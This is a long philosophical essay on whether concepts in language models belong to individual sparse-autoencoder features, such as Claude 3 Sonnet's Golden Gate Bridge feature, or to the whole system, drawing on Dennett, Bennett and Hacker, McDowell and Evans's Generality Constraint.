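# Do concepts belong to a neural network's features or to the whole system? The personal and subpersonal levels in interpreting AI

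## Two levels of psychological description, and what a network feature is

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal workings of neural networks, especially language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. Much of their work is finding "features", which are directions in a network's activity that respond to some property of the input and can affect the output. They usually name a feature after the thing it responds to, and many also call it one of the model's concepts. Philosophers of mind have long distinguished descriptions of a whole thinker from descriptions of the thinker's parts, and some of them hold that only a whole thinker can have concepts. These two ways of talking conflict in a well-known case from 2024.

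### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) described features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. When the network processes a text, each neuron takes a numerical value called its activation. The activations at one stage of the processing form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a mixture of the activations in fixed proportions. The method rests on the hypothesis that when a text mentions the bridge, the activations move along a direction that the network uses for the bridge and for little else.

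Nobody can find such directions by inspecting neurons one at a time. Templeton and colleagues assume that networks use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by letting the feature directions overlap slightly. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Their data are consistent with this assumption. For 82% of the features in a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

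To pull the directions apart they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on activations recorded halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. It approximates each list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, each $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and large total strength, so most of the $f_i$ are zero. The largest autoencoder had room for about 34 million features, of which about 12 million were ever active in the researchers' sample. On average, fewer than 300 were active at any one token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations at that layer, so the features leave up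 to 35% unexplained.

The autoencoder does not label its features. People, or other language models, name each feature after reading the passages on which it is most active. For the Golden Gate feature, the name fits the strongest activations very well. Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand of the feature's activations from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text), and the strong activations all scored high. The feature was also active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and no other feature had a higher average activation in any of their examples. Pictures of the bridge also activated it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language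 Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives "the colored bridge in SF" as a phrase that activates the feature without naming the bridge.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activated, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and various monuments. An early online response, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that researchers were naming features after their strongest examples, and that most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued in their paper that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour and that very weak ones probably mean little. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to explain outputs, but it helps less in deciding what the feature stands for, because it sets aside most of the occasions on which the feature is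 active.

A feature might also fail to activate when its supposed subject is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure and offered the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) has since examined the problem in TopK autoencoders, a later design that lets only a fixed number of features be active at once. A feature that looks interpretable on the examples that activate it most strongly can stop activating when someone rewords the passage without changing its meaning, and these failures are concentrated in rare features. The study does not cover the Golden Gate feature, which did well on paraphrases and translations, but a feature that missed half the ways of referring to a bridge would be a poor candidate for anyone's concept of it.

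Researchers can steer a network by overwriting a feature's strength $f_i$ while the network is running. Holding the strength at a fixed value is called clamping. The Golden Gate feature became famous through an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times the highest value it normally reaches. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet usually says that it is an AI and has none. With the feature clamped, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours. According to its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

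Another feature was active on code that adds numbers. When the researchers clamped it to five times its maximum activation and asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. So steering can change the result of a calculation in the way the feature's label suggests, as well as make the model bring up a particular topic.

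Anthropic's announcement of the demonstration describes "millions of concepts" that activate inside the model, one of which was "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". Beckmann and Queloz argue more fully for a more careful conclusion, that the model has acquired a "functional analogue" of conceptual understanding. A correlation with the bridge is not enough to make a feature *about* the bridge, they say, because any system that predicts text well will contain internal variables that correlate with things in the world. They rely on the combination of two further findings, that the feature brings together very different presentations of the bridge and that steering indicates the system uses the feature in producing its output. They add that training selects internal states for their effects. On some theories, this gives a state the function of representing something, and so makes it possible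 for the state to represent wrongly.

As of October 2026, sparse autoencoders have been studied extensively, but how well they work is disputed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and reported that differences in design, aims and test conditions make the method hard to evaluate. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders with key parts frozen at or near random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability). A good score therefore does not show that the network itself uses the directions an autoencoder finds.

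Even if the Golden Gate feature is everything its discoverers took it to be, it is still a direction in the activity of one layer, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet as a whole produced the strange answers. In a steering experiment, researchers change one part of the model and observe the behavior of the whole. They would get the same result whether the concept belongs to the part, to the whole, or to neither.

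### The personal and the subpersonal level

Daniel Dennett drew the distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), using pain as his example. Someone touches a hot stove and snatches her hand away because she feels pain in it. This explains her action by describing her, the person. In Dennett's view, explanation of this kind can't go on to account for how she could tell that it was a pain, or that it was in her hand and not her foot, beyond the fact that she just could.

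The question of how the hand came to move has a different sort of answer. Nerve endings in the skin respond to heat, signals travel to the spinal cord, a reflex contracts the arm muscles, and other signals go on to the brain. Dennett placed this account at "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". It covers only parts of her and events in those parts, and none of the parts is in pain. Dennett held that a theorist who describes the nerves is no longer talking about the pain, and should not expect any physiological term to refer to it.

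Pain makes the contrast between the two levels look sharper than it often is, because nobody is tempted to say that a nerve hurts. But psychologists also describe parts of people in words borrowed from the description of people. For example, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model of working memory explains how a person does a sum in her head by dividing the capacity among components, one of which, the phonological loop, stores and *rehearses* speech-like sounds. Rehearsing is something people do, but this description is subpersonal because it is about a component. Some philosophers call this borrowing the "mereological fallacy", the error of ascribing to a part what can only be true of the whole, while most cognitive scientists find it harmless and useful. "This feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge" is the same kind of description, because it is about a part and the word "represents"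 goes beyond the arithmetic of activations.

Whether a machine has a personal level as well as a subpersonal one depends on what "person" means. Some philosophers mean a rational and reflective agent whom others can hold responsible for what she does. In that sense infants and nonhuman animals have no personal level, and a language model presumably has none either. Most cognitive scientists mean only an individual, a whole cognitive system. They describe a rat's personality or an AI system's command of a language at the personal level without supposing that either has duties or rights. This second meaning is enough to apply Dennett's distinction to Claude, because it requires only a difference between what the system does and what goes on in its parts. It doesn't grant the model moral standing or settle how much of our psychological vocabulary is true of the model as a whole.

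Templeton and colleagues' research shows this difference. They confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But in their largest autoencoder they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They take this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had extracted, and they note that a combination of related features can pick out something that has no feature of its own. Either explanation may be right, but they needed neither to know that the model could list the boroughs, because they had seen it do so.

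### Contents, vehicles and concepts

A second distinction, between vehicle and content, cuts across the two levels. When lines on a map represent a coastline, the lines are the vehicle, and the content is the shape they represent the coast as having. Vehicle and content have different properties; the lines, for example, are thin and printed in blue, while the coast is neither. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies the distinction to neural networks, where a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. Researchers can ask what contents a model has learned to represent and, separately, which internal structures serve as the vehicles.

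Someone could be right about one of these questions and wrong about the other. For instance, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that many disappointing results with autoencoders come from looking for a single straight direction when the network's representation lies along a curved surface. If so, the earlier researchers identified the wrong vehicle but may still have been right about the content.

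Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents, which obscures the distinction. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's online post on the field's vocabulary, collects examples from well-known papers in which a feature is first something inside the network and then a property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also uses the word both ways. In stating its underlying hypothesis, it describes features as the "meaningful concepts" that a network represents, but a little later it uses "features" for the units of the autoencoder. Anthropic's announcements of the steered model and of the paper came out in the same week and use "concept" just as inconsistently. Concepts activate in the first, which makes them vehicles, but are "represented inside" the model in the second, which makes them contents.

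The simplest option is to use "feature" only for the direction. The direction is then a vehicle that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, or something about it. Where the *concept* fits depends on what a concept is, and philosophers have given three main answers.

On one account, a concept is a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language, that combines with others to form whole thoughts. Jerry Fodor was its best-known defender. On this view, a concept is a vehicle with a content, so a feature is at least the right kind of thing to be a concept.

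On another account, a concept is an ability. To have the concept of a bridge is to be able to do things such as tell bridges from viaducts and piers, draw the right conclusions from the fact that something is a bridge, and think many different thoughts about bridges. Gareth Evans gave the version most relevant to language models. An ability belongs to whoever can exercise it and is distinct from the machinery that makes it possible, much as a car's capacity to reach 200 kilometres an hour is distinct from its engine.

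The third account derives from Gottlob Frege and takes a concept to be an abstract sense, a way of thinking about something that many thinkers can share. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it in different ways, so they express different senses. Senses are not located in anybody's head, so a model could at most grasp one, and a feature might help explain how.

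The accounts agree that a concept is distinct from a thinker's possession of it. A feature is also distinct from the system it belongs to, so researchers who label a feature with a concept could be attributing different things to either one. The label on the Golden Gate feature might mean only that a direction in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet carries information about the bridge and affects what the model writes. The 2024 evidence for this is fairly good. The label might also mean that this direction *is* a concept, or that Claude as a whole can think about the bridge. The experiments do not distinguish between these two readings.

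## The argument from levels: a part of a thinker is not a thinker

Some philosophers would deny that the Golden Gate feature thinks about the bridge no matter what the experiments had found, because they object to the kind of thing a feature is. Thinking is something that people do, and perhaps some animals and machines. A feature is only a part of a machine. Applied to this feature, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

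1. To apply a concept is to do something that can be correct or incorrect, and that one can do for a reason.
2. Only a whole thinker does things like that.
3. The Golden Gate feature is a part of Claude 3 Sonnet and is not itself a whole thinker.
4. So the Golden Gate feature applies no concept.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

The first premise describes cases like that of a tourist who points at San Francisco's Bay Bridge and calls it the Golden Gate. She has applied a concept wrongly, and if a friend tells her that the Golden Gate is orange and this bridge is grey, she has a reason to change her mind. A mechanism can also be in error. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast has given a false alarm, and if Beckmann and Queloz are right that training can give internal states a function, a feature could also be in error when it is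 active on a passage about some other bridge. But nobody can give the alarm or the feature a reason to reconsider. The feature's strength is calculated, and it changes only when the input or the network does. Claude as a whole does at least withdraw claims when users object to them. Philosophers disagree about whether it does so for reasons, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer, because its conclusion is only about the feature.

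The third premise has two halves because being part of a thinker does not by itself prevent something from being a thinker. The members of a committee are parts of the committee, and each of them thinks. Nobody has suggested that a feature is like a committee member, so this premise is fairly safe. Most of the controversy is about the second premise.

### Wittgenstein, Kenny, and Bennett and Hacker

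Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in section 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind or is conscious. His point was about what it makes sense to say. We learn to use "sees" and "blind" in connection with what people do, such as turning to look at things or walking into them. A stone does none of this, so it is neither sighted nor blind. In section 360 he extended the point to thinking, in reply to an imagined speaker who protests that a machine can't think.

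Wittgenstein's remark counts against the Golden Gate feature because a feature does nothing that resembles human behaviour. The remark doesn't mention parts, and it leaves open whether a whole machine could resemble us closely enough.

Anthony Kenny's 1971 essay *The Homunculus Fallacy* turned the remark into a criticism of psychology. Suppose someone explains sight by saying that the eye forms an image and something in the brain looks at it. This doesn't explain how the inner thing sees, and putting a smaller viewer inside it raises the same question again. Kenny thought that scientists, though few believe in a literal homunculus, or little man, make the same error whenever they describe a part of a person in words that belong to the whole person. The description can then pass for an explanation. He defined the fallacy as applying such words to anything too unlike a human being for them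 to fit, so it covers whole computers as well as brains.

Saying that Claude recognises the Golden Gate Bridge because a feature recognises it explains nothing if "recognises" means the same thing both times, since the feature's recognition would then need explaining too. Interpretability researchers can avoid this regress because they know what the feature's activity consists of. They can describe it as a sum of activations in fixed proportions, which requires no inner viewer.

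Bennett and Hacker, a neuroscientist and a philosopher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They called the error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, and found it throughout contemporary neuroscience. Neuroscientists write that the brain perceives, guesses and believes, or that one hemisphere knows something the other doesn't. Bennett and Hacker argued that this makes no sense, and that the brain's activity makes it possible "for us - not for it" to perceive and think. They also rejected the defence that such talk is only a manner of speaking, because neuroscientists explain a person's ability to perceive or know something by saying that part of her brain perceives or knows it.

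Dennett took this to be his own distinction between levels under another name, but Bennett and Hacker (2006) denied it in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*. Dennett had denied that the brain is in pain on the grounds that pains are "non-mechanical" and the brain's processes are mechanical. Bennett and Hacker's own examples are all mechanical: a bracket clock keeps time but its fusee (the cone-shaped pulley that evens out the pull of the spring) does not, and an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. Their version is therefore the better one to apply to a neural network, because someone can believe that Claude is entirely arithmetic and still hold that no feature does what Claude does.

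The clock example doesn't establish a general rule, since some properties belong to both wholes and parts. Bennett and Hacker point out that a leg can hurt, a head can itch, and the stomach digests food just as the animal does. So we have to work out for each word whether it can apply to a part. Bennett and Hacker argue that "knows" and "believes" apply only to the whole creature, because knowledge is a set of abilities, which a creature shows in what it does. A child who sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it thinks that the cat is there. Her brain can't toddle over, look under the sofa or be puzzled to find nothing. The brain is the "vehicle" of her abilities, in that she would not have them without the right neural structures.

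John Searle objected that the fallacy isn't mereological, because a brain is part of a person's body and not part of a person. Bennett and Hacker answered that a brain is part of a human being, and that Wittgenstein was talking about human beings. One could similarly object to the third premise that the Golden Gate feature is part of a network, and that "Claude" may name something other than the network. That would affect who the thinker is, if there is one, but it wouldn't make the feature a thinker.

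### Dennett's reply

Dennett answered Bennett and Hacker at a debate in New York in December 2006, and his contribution was published in 2007. He agreed that attributing full belief, decision or pain to the brain would be a mistake. But he thought it was a surprising empirical fact that parts of our brains do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that the likeness is close enough to justify stretching the words. A young child can *sort of* believe that her father is a doctor, though she knows little about what doctors are. In the same way, part of someone's brain can sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead. Dennett defended this as part of the intentional stance, his method of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, and said it had produced hypotheses that scientists could test.

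Dänzer (2023) points out in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* that Dennett emphatically rejected attributing beliefs and inferences to subsystems of the brain in 1969, but fully endorsed it by 1978. An answer to Kenny's regress made the change possible. The regress is vicious only if the inner agent is as clever as the person it is meant to explain. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, describes how Dennett avoids this by attributing simpler and simpler psychological properties to smaller and smaller parts, until the parts are so simple that a switch could do their work.

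Bennett and Hacker replied that if the parts of the brain only sort of believe things, then the explanations only sort of make sense. They asked whether sort of believing something gives a part of the brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They accepted the example of the child but denied that it helps Dennett. She says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office when someone asks where the doctor is, so she meets some of the ordinary criteria for belief, while a part of the brain meets none. They asked Dennett for an experiment that would show that her prefrontal cortex sort of believes the cat is under the sofa. They also thought that stretching the meaning of words can hide the lack of an explanation. After surgeons cut the connection between a patient's hemispheres, the patient may be unable to explain what her left hand is doing. The cut and the different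 functions of the hemispheres partly explain this. Bennett and Hacker thought that saying one hemisphere "does not know" what the other saw adds nothing to that explanation.

It is fair to ask for an experiment, and some descriptions of features meet that request better than others. In his foreword to the 2003 book by Bennett and Hacker, the physiologist Denis Noble suggested testing new scientific uses of words by stating the opposite claim and asking whether any conceivable experiment could decide between the two. The claim that the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet carries information about addition passes this test, because if the feature carried none, clamping it should not have made the model add instead of multiply. But if a researcher says the feature *believes* that the code adds numbers, no further experiment seems to distinguish this from the claim about information, so the word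 "believes" contributes nothing.

This suggests a middle position, in which the parts of a system have content but don't have beliefs, make guesses or apply concepts. Dennett held something like it in 1969. Dänzer notes that Dennett rejected inner believers but accepted explanations that ascribe content to states of the nervous system. Dennett and some others later went further, and a few philosophers now hold that words such as "prefers" are literally true of neurons.

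Bennett and Hacker would reject even the middle position. Neuroscientists speak of maps in the visual cortex because points in the visual field correspond to patterns of activity there. Bennett and Hacker argue that this mapping is not a map, because a map needs conventions and someone who can read it and find their way by it. Dendrochronologists can work out a tree's age from its rings, but nobody concludes that the tree has encoded its age. This comparison would settle the matter if the Golden Gate feature were merely correlated with the bridge. It fits less well given that steering has shown that later stages of the network respond to the feature in ways that suit its content, whereas no part of a tree responds to the number of its rings. Bennett and Hacker could reply that this is only cause and effect and that nobody is reading anything. The disagreement is then about whether "represents"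 requires a reader, and a philosopher can accept that it does not and still hold that only whole thinkers apply concepts.

### Hornsby, McDowell and the frog

Other philosophers defend the second premise by asking what kind of explanation thought requires. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defended the distinction between levels as Dennett first drew it and complained that much later work had neglected it. Suppose someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain. The "because" connects her belief to her action and shows why the action made sense to her. Hornsby held that we can see this sort of causation only when we consider the person, so a description of her neurons firing does not give her reason at a lower level.

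John McDowell's 1994 paper *The Content of Perceptual Experience* makes a similar point about a simpler creature. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, which describes recordings from fibres in the frog's optic nerve. Some of the fibres responded best to a small, dark, moving object, which is how a nearby insect would appear. The title describes the eye as reporting to the brain, and McDowell contrasts this with what the eye tells the frog. Both phrases are metaphors, but for different things. The first describes one part of the animal sending signals to another. In the second, the frog becomes aware of an insect, and it is the frog, which lives among insects and eats them, that can use this information.

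McDowell used the case to separate the constitutive question of what it is for the frog to perceive an insect from the enabling question of what has to go on inside a frog for it to be able to do so. He had no objection to enabling accounts, and allowed that, to explain how the frog perceives insects, scientists may need to describe its parts *as if* they passed messages about insects. The mistake is to offer such an account as an answer to the constitutive question.

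The optic fibres resemble the Golden Gate feature quite closely. Both are internal states that respond to a kind of thing, and researchers named both after what they respond to. On McDowell's view, the discovery that one direction is active for English and Japanese text about the bridge and for photographs of it is an enabling discovery. It helps explain how Claude could think about the bridge, if it can, but not what its thinking about the bridge would be. This doesn't require either Claude or the frog to be a person. *Beyond persons* (2008) extends the personal/subpersonal distinction to all agents, biological or artificial, by separating an agent's interactions with its environment from the computations that enable them. It criticises artificial-life researchers who claim to do without the distinction but describe their creations as agents throughout.

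McDowell's contrast works better as a warning than as an argument, because it doesn't settle which facts are constitutive and which are merely enabling. The movement of a gas's molecules constitutes its temperature, rather than merely enabling the gas to be hot. Many philosophers think that having a thought likewise consists, at least in part, in having internal states with the right causes and effects. They would say that some facts about features belong in the constitutive account. McDowell needs a reason to think them wrong, and the frog example doesn't give him one. It shows that the constitutive and enabling questions are different, but their answers may still overlap.

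### Doubts about a separate personal level

In *Personal and Sub-Personal: A Difference without a Distinction* (2000), José Bermúdez disputed the claim that explanations of people are independent of explanations of their parts. If they were independent, facts about features could never help explain why a system thought what it did. Bermúdez accepted that there are two kinds of explanation, but distinguished two ways the lower might bear on the higher. A vertical explanation shows why a type of cause has its effects, as the structure of glass explains why it breaks when struck. A horizontal explanation cites an earlier event as the cause, as when a ball breaks a window. Defenders of the personal level can usually accept vertical explanations that cite facts about the brain. Bermúdez argued that some central facts about persons also need horizontal explanations, in which a subpersonal event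 is part of the cause.

Golden Gate Claude is a good example for Bermúdez, because a change in one layer caused its strange answers and nothing in the conversation gave Claude a reason for them. A defender of Hornsby's view would reply that we should expect this when someone interferes with the machinery. A blow to the head can also make a person talk nonsense, and nobody looks for her reasons. But when a user asks about San Francisco and Claude mentions the bridge, the user's question makes the answer appropriate. Steering therefore gives clear horizontal explanations of abnormal cases and leaves the normal ones in dispute, although researchers would say that the same feature contributes to the answers in both.

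Robert Rupert doubts that there is a personal level. In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* (2018), he argues that cognitive scientists posit whatever states best explain behaviour, rather than taking the facts about persons from common sense or introspection and then looking for the machinery underneath. On his view, a special level of description is justified only if it is useful in that work. This is a serious objection to Hornsby and McDowell, who treat the personal level as a separate realm with its own standards. It is less serious for Bennett and Hacker. They need only the distinction between a thing and its parts, such as a clock and its fusee, and someone who thinks that psychology has a single level can still accept that distinction.

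Philosophers have applied "personal" and "subpersonal" both to descriptions and to the states described. Dänzer, in a 2023 paper in *Philosophy*, recommends applying them to statements first. The level of a statement then depends on what it is "transparently about", which is roughly what it openly presents as its subject. "Claude knows where the bridge is" is about the whole system, and "this direction is active on the word *bridge*" is about a part. Dänzer also recommends keeping the distinction thin, which means building no disputed theory into it. Hornsby and McDowell use a thick version, which includes the claim that explanations of persons are independent of computational explanations and do not reduce to them.

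On the thin version, a difference between statements doesn't show that they describe different states. Following Zoe Drayson, Dänzer points out that many philosophers of mind take a person's belief and a certain computational state in her brain to be one thing under two descriptions. They may be wrong, but the distinction between levels doesn't refute them. So even if features belong to subpersonal descriptions and concepts to personal ones, a feature may still be, or partly be, the state that people describe when they say that Claude has the concept. The second premise therefore has to rest on Wittgenstein's and Bennett and Hacker's claims about what doing something for a reason involves. Those claims are strong enough to exclude a feature, because a feature can't consider an objection and has no other concepts to weigh against this one.

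### What facts about parts can show

Even if the argument succeeds and no feature applies a concept, research on features can still bear on whether the model has concepts. Bennett and Hacker's own clock example shows why. Imagine two clocks whose hands show the right time all afternoon. One has a working movement. The other has an empty case, and a person hidden behind the wall turns its hands while watching the first. No part of either clock keeps time, but the first clock as a whole does, and someone could discover this by opening them both up.

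So whether a whole has a property can depend on its parts even when no part has it. Having a concept may not depend on the parts as timekeeping does, because behaviour might be enough to settle who has a concept, however the thinker produces it. Even then, facts about the parts would be relevant as evidence, because behaviour in a few tests has many possible causes, and those causes affect what the system will do next. Bennett and Hacker accept that facts about the brain are relevant in this way. They describe neuroscience as correlating neural activity with the exercise of psychological powers, and brain damage with the loss of those powers.

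*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a mistake it calls the localisation fallacy. Researchers find a circuit that a model uses to perform a task soundly. When the model performs the task without that circuit, they infer that it isn't using a sound procedure and doesn't understand what it is doing. This tacitly assumes that only that circuit could do the task soundly, which may be false in a network with many parallel mechanisms. If researchers found the Golden Gate feature inactive on a passage about the bridge, they would learn something about the feature, but they could not yet say that Claude had failed to understand what the passage was about.

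### The charge against talk about AI

Critics have alleged a mereological fallacy in talk about AI, but usually in talk about chatbots rather than features. Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, argues that psychological words make sense only of a human being as a whole, and counts the mind and the model among the parts to which people wrongly apply them. This seems to be the wrong name for the mistake, if it is one. A chatbot is not part of a human being, and a user who says that her chatbot is sad means the whole of it. Bennett and Hacker think it is a mistake to say that a computer literally remembers or calculates, since calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules. But they say that this mistake involves no mereological fallacy, whereas saying the same of a brain does. They call it "doubly mistaken" to treat the brain as a computer and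 then ascribe thoughts to its parts.

Mollema has a stronger argument, which draws on Wittgenstein's remark rather than on the distinction between parts and wholes. Language models converse convincingly through a screen, but they lack a body and do not maintain themselves as living things do, so they don't resemble human beings in the way that matters. This argument counts against Claude having thoughts at all, so it gives no special reason to deny them to features.

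A related error runs in the opposite direction, from the parts to the whole. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, calls it the mereological quantifier shift. Let $I_1, I_2, \dots$ be properties that someone takes as signs of consciousness. The faulty inference is

$$\forall i\,\exists x_i\, I_i(x_i) \quad\therefore\quad \exists x\,\forall i\, I_i(x)$$

The first formula means that each property belongs to some component, and the second means that a single thing has all of them. In an AI product, the memory may be in a database, the planning in one run of the model and the self-assessment in a separate program. Users see one name and one conversation and assume that one thing has all these properties. Khadangi is writing about consciousness, but the same reasoning applies to concepts. If one feature tracks the bridge and another mechanism produces the conclusion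 that cars can cross it, we still have to show that one thinker does both.

Interpretability researchers mostly avoid the original fallacy, because they make the whole model the subject of the sentence. Templeton and colleagues write of concepts that the *network* represents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes interpreting AI in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire, and ascribes these to AI systems. It considers the objection that facts about the algorithm could predict everything a system does, and replies that such predictions would not tell us *why* the system acted. This is close to Hornsby's reason for wanting a personal level. Claims like these may be false of current models, but they don't ascribe to a part what belongs to the whole.

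The charge fits better when researchers apply psychological verbs to components, saying that a feature recognises a bridge or that a circuit decides on an answer. Most of these sentences can be harmlessly restated as claims about activity and its effects, and a writer who can restate them has committed no fallacy. Kenny's fallacy occurs when the explanation of how Claude recognises the bridge requires the feature itself to recognise it.

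The charge doesn't apply to the claim that a feature *is* a concept, because thinkers have and apply concepts but are not concepts themselves. Similarly, speakers use words to make assertions, but the words don't assert anything. Someone who thinks, as Fodor did, that concepts are mental representations can accept every premise of the argument, agree that the Golden Gate feature applies no concept, and still hold that the feature is the concept Claude applies. To rule this out, the objector must also defend the view that a concept is an ability of the thinker, which doesn't follow from the distinction between parts and wholes.

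## Evans's argument: a concept is an ability exercised by a thinker

Gareth Evans held that a concept is an ability of the thinker. His argument, in section 4.3 of *The Varieties of Reference* (published posthumously in 1982 and edited by John McDowell), starts from the structure of thoughts and does not appeal to parts and wholes. If the argument succeeds, the Golden Gate feature is the wrong kind of thing to be a concept, however reliably it responds to the bridge.

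### Structure without inner elements

The thought that John is happy shares something with the thought that Harry is happy, and something else with the thought that John is sad. On Fodor's view, anyone who thinks that John is happy has an inner symbol for John joined to an inner symbol for happiness. Evans did not want to commit himself to inner symbols. He proposed that a thought has structure because the thinker exercises "several distinct conceptual abilities" in having it. Someone who thinks that John is happy and later that Harry is happy exercises the same ability twice, and we call that ability having the concept of happiness.

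Writing has a structure of this kind. A child who writes "bridge" in pencil exercises her ability to spell the word and her ability to form letters. If she types the word, she uses the same spelling ability, and if she writes "tunnel" in pencil, she uses the same ability to form letters. But we can't divide the pencil marks into some that are the spelling and others that are the handwriting.

Evans thought that sentences could lack structure but thoughts could not. For example, the people of San Francisco might agree that a certain flag on a tower means that the Golden Gate Bridge is closed. No part of the flag stands for the bridge, but anyone who understands the flag has to think of the bridge and think of it as closed.

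These abilities consist of knowledge. In *The Structure of Thoughts*, Lievers quotes Evans as saying that knowing what it is for "*a* is *F*" to be true results from two pieces of knowledge, which Evans calls an Idea of an object and a concept. In this strict vocabulary, nobody has a *concept* of the Golden Gate Bridge, because the bridge is an object and not a property, but the looser usage does no harm here. An Idea of an object belongs to a wider conception of a world of such objects and of what makes one different from another. Two bridges could have the same shape and colour and still be different bridges, because they stand in different places. On Evans's account, a thinker who did not grasp this would not have an Idea of either bridge.

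### The Generality Constraint

Under Evans's Generality Constraint, someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also have "the conceptual resources" to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which she has a conception.

| | is orange | is closed |
|---|---|---|
| **The Golden Gate Bridge** | The Golden Gate Bridge is orange | The Golden Gate Bridge is closed |
| **The Bay Bridge** | The Bay Bridge is orange | The Bay Bridge is closed |

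Suppose a tourist can think that the Golden Gate Bridge is orange and that the Bay Bridge is closed. She therefore has a conception of being orange and a conception of being closed. Since she can also think about both bridges, Evans's Generality Constraint requires that she be able to think that the Golden Gate Bridge is closed and that the Bay Bridge is orange. The thought about the Bay Bridge is false, but she has to be able to have it in order to reject it.

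In symbols, let $T$ be the set of thoughts open to her, each written as an object paired with a property, and let $P$ be the set of properties of which she has a conception. The constraint is then

$$(a, F) \in T \;\Rightarrow\; (a, G) \in T \quad \text{for every } G \in P$$

Evans pictured each thought as lying where two series cross, one of thoughts about the same object and the other of thoughts that apply the same concept. In a grid with a row for each object and a column for each property, his formula covers only the rows. It says that a thinker who can think one thing about an object can also think of it as having any other property she has a concept of. If she can think at least one thing about each object, the columns fill up as well. The gap between the number of thoughts and the number of abilities grows with the size of the grid. With 40 objects and 60 properties, 100 abilities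 give 2,400 thoughts.

The constraint concerns what a thinker is equipped to think, so it still holds if most of the thoughts never occur to her, or if fatigue or lack of interest keeps her from some of them. Evans ruled out a person who can have the two thoughts on the diagonal but is "conceptually debarred" from the other two. If someone seemed to be like that, we should conclude that we had misdescribed her. Perhaps she learned "the Bay Bridge is closed" from a phrasebook, as a single sound to make when traffic stops.

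No fact about one feature taken alone could satisfy this condition. The Golden Gate feature is active on many sentences about the bridge, so at best it corresponds to the label on the first row of the grid. Suppose two networks each have a direction that is active on exactly the same passages. One is a chatbot that can go on to produce any of the thoughts in the row, or at least sentences that express them. The other is a filter that sorts photographs and captions into two folders, "Golden Gate" and "other". Only the chatbot is even a candidate for meeting the condition, because of what the rest of its network can do. A researcher can describe the feature by its relations to everything else in the model, including the states with which it combines, but that description is no longer about one feature.

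### Why thought should be general

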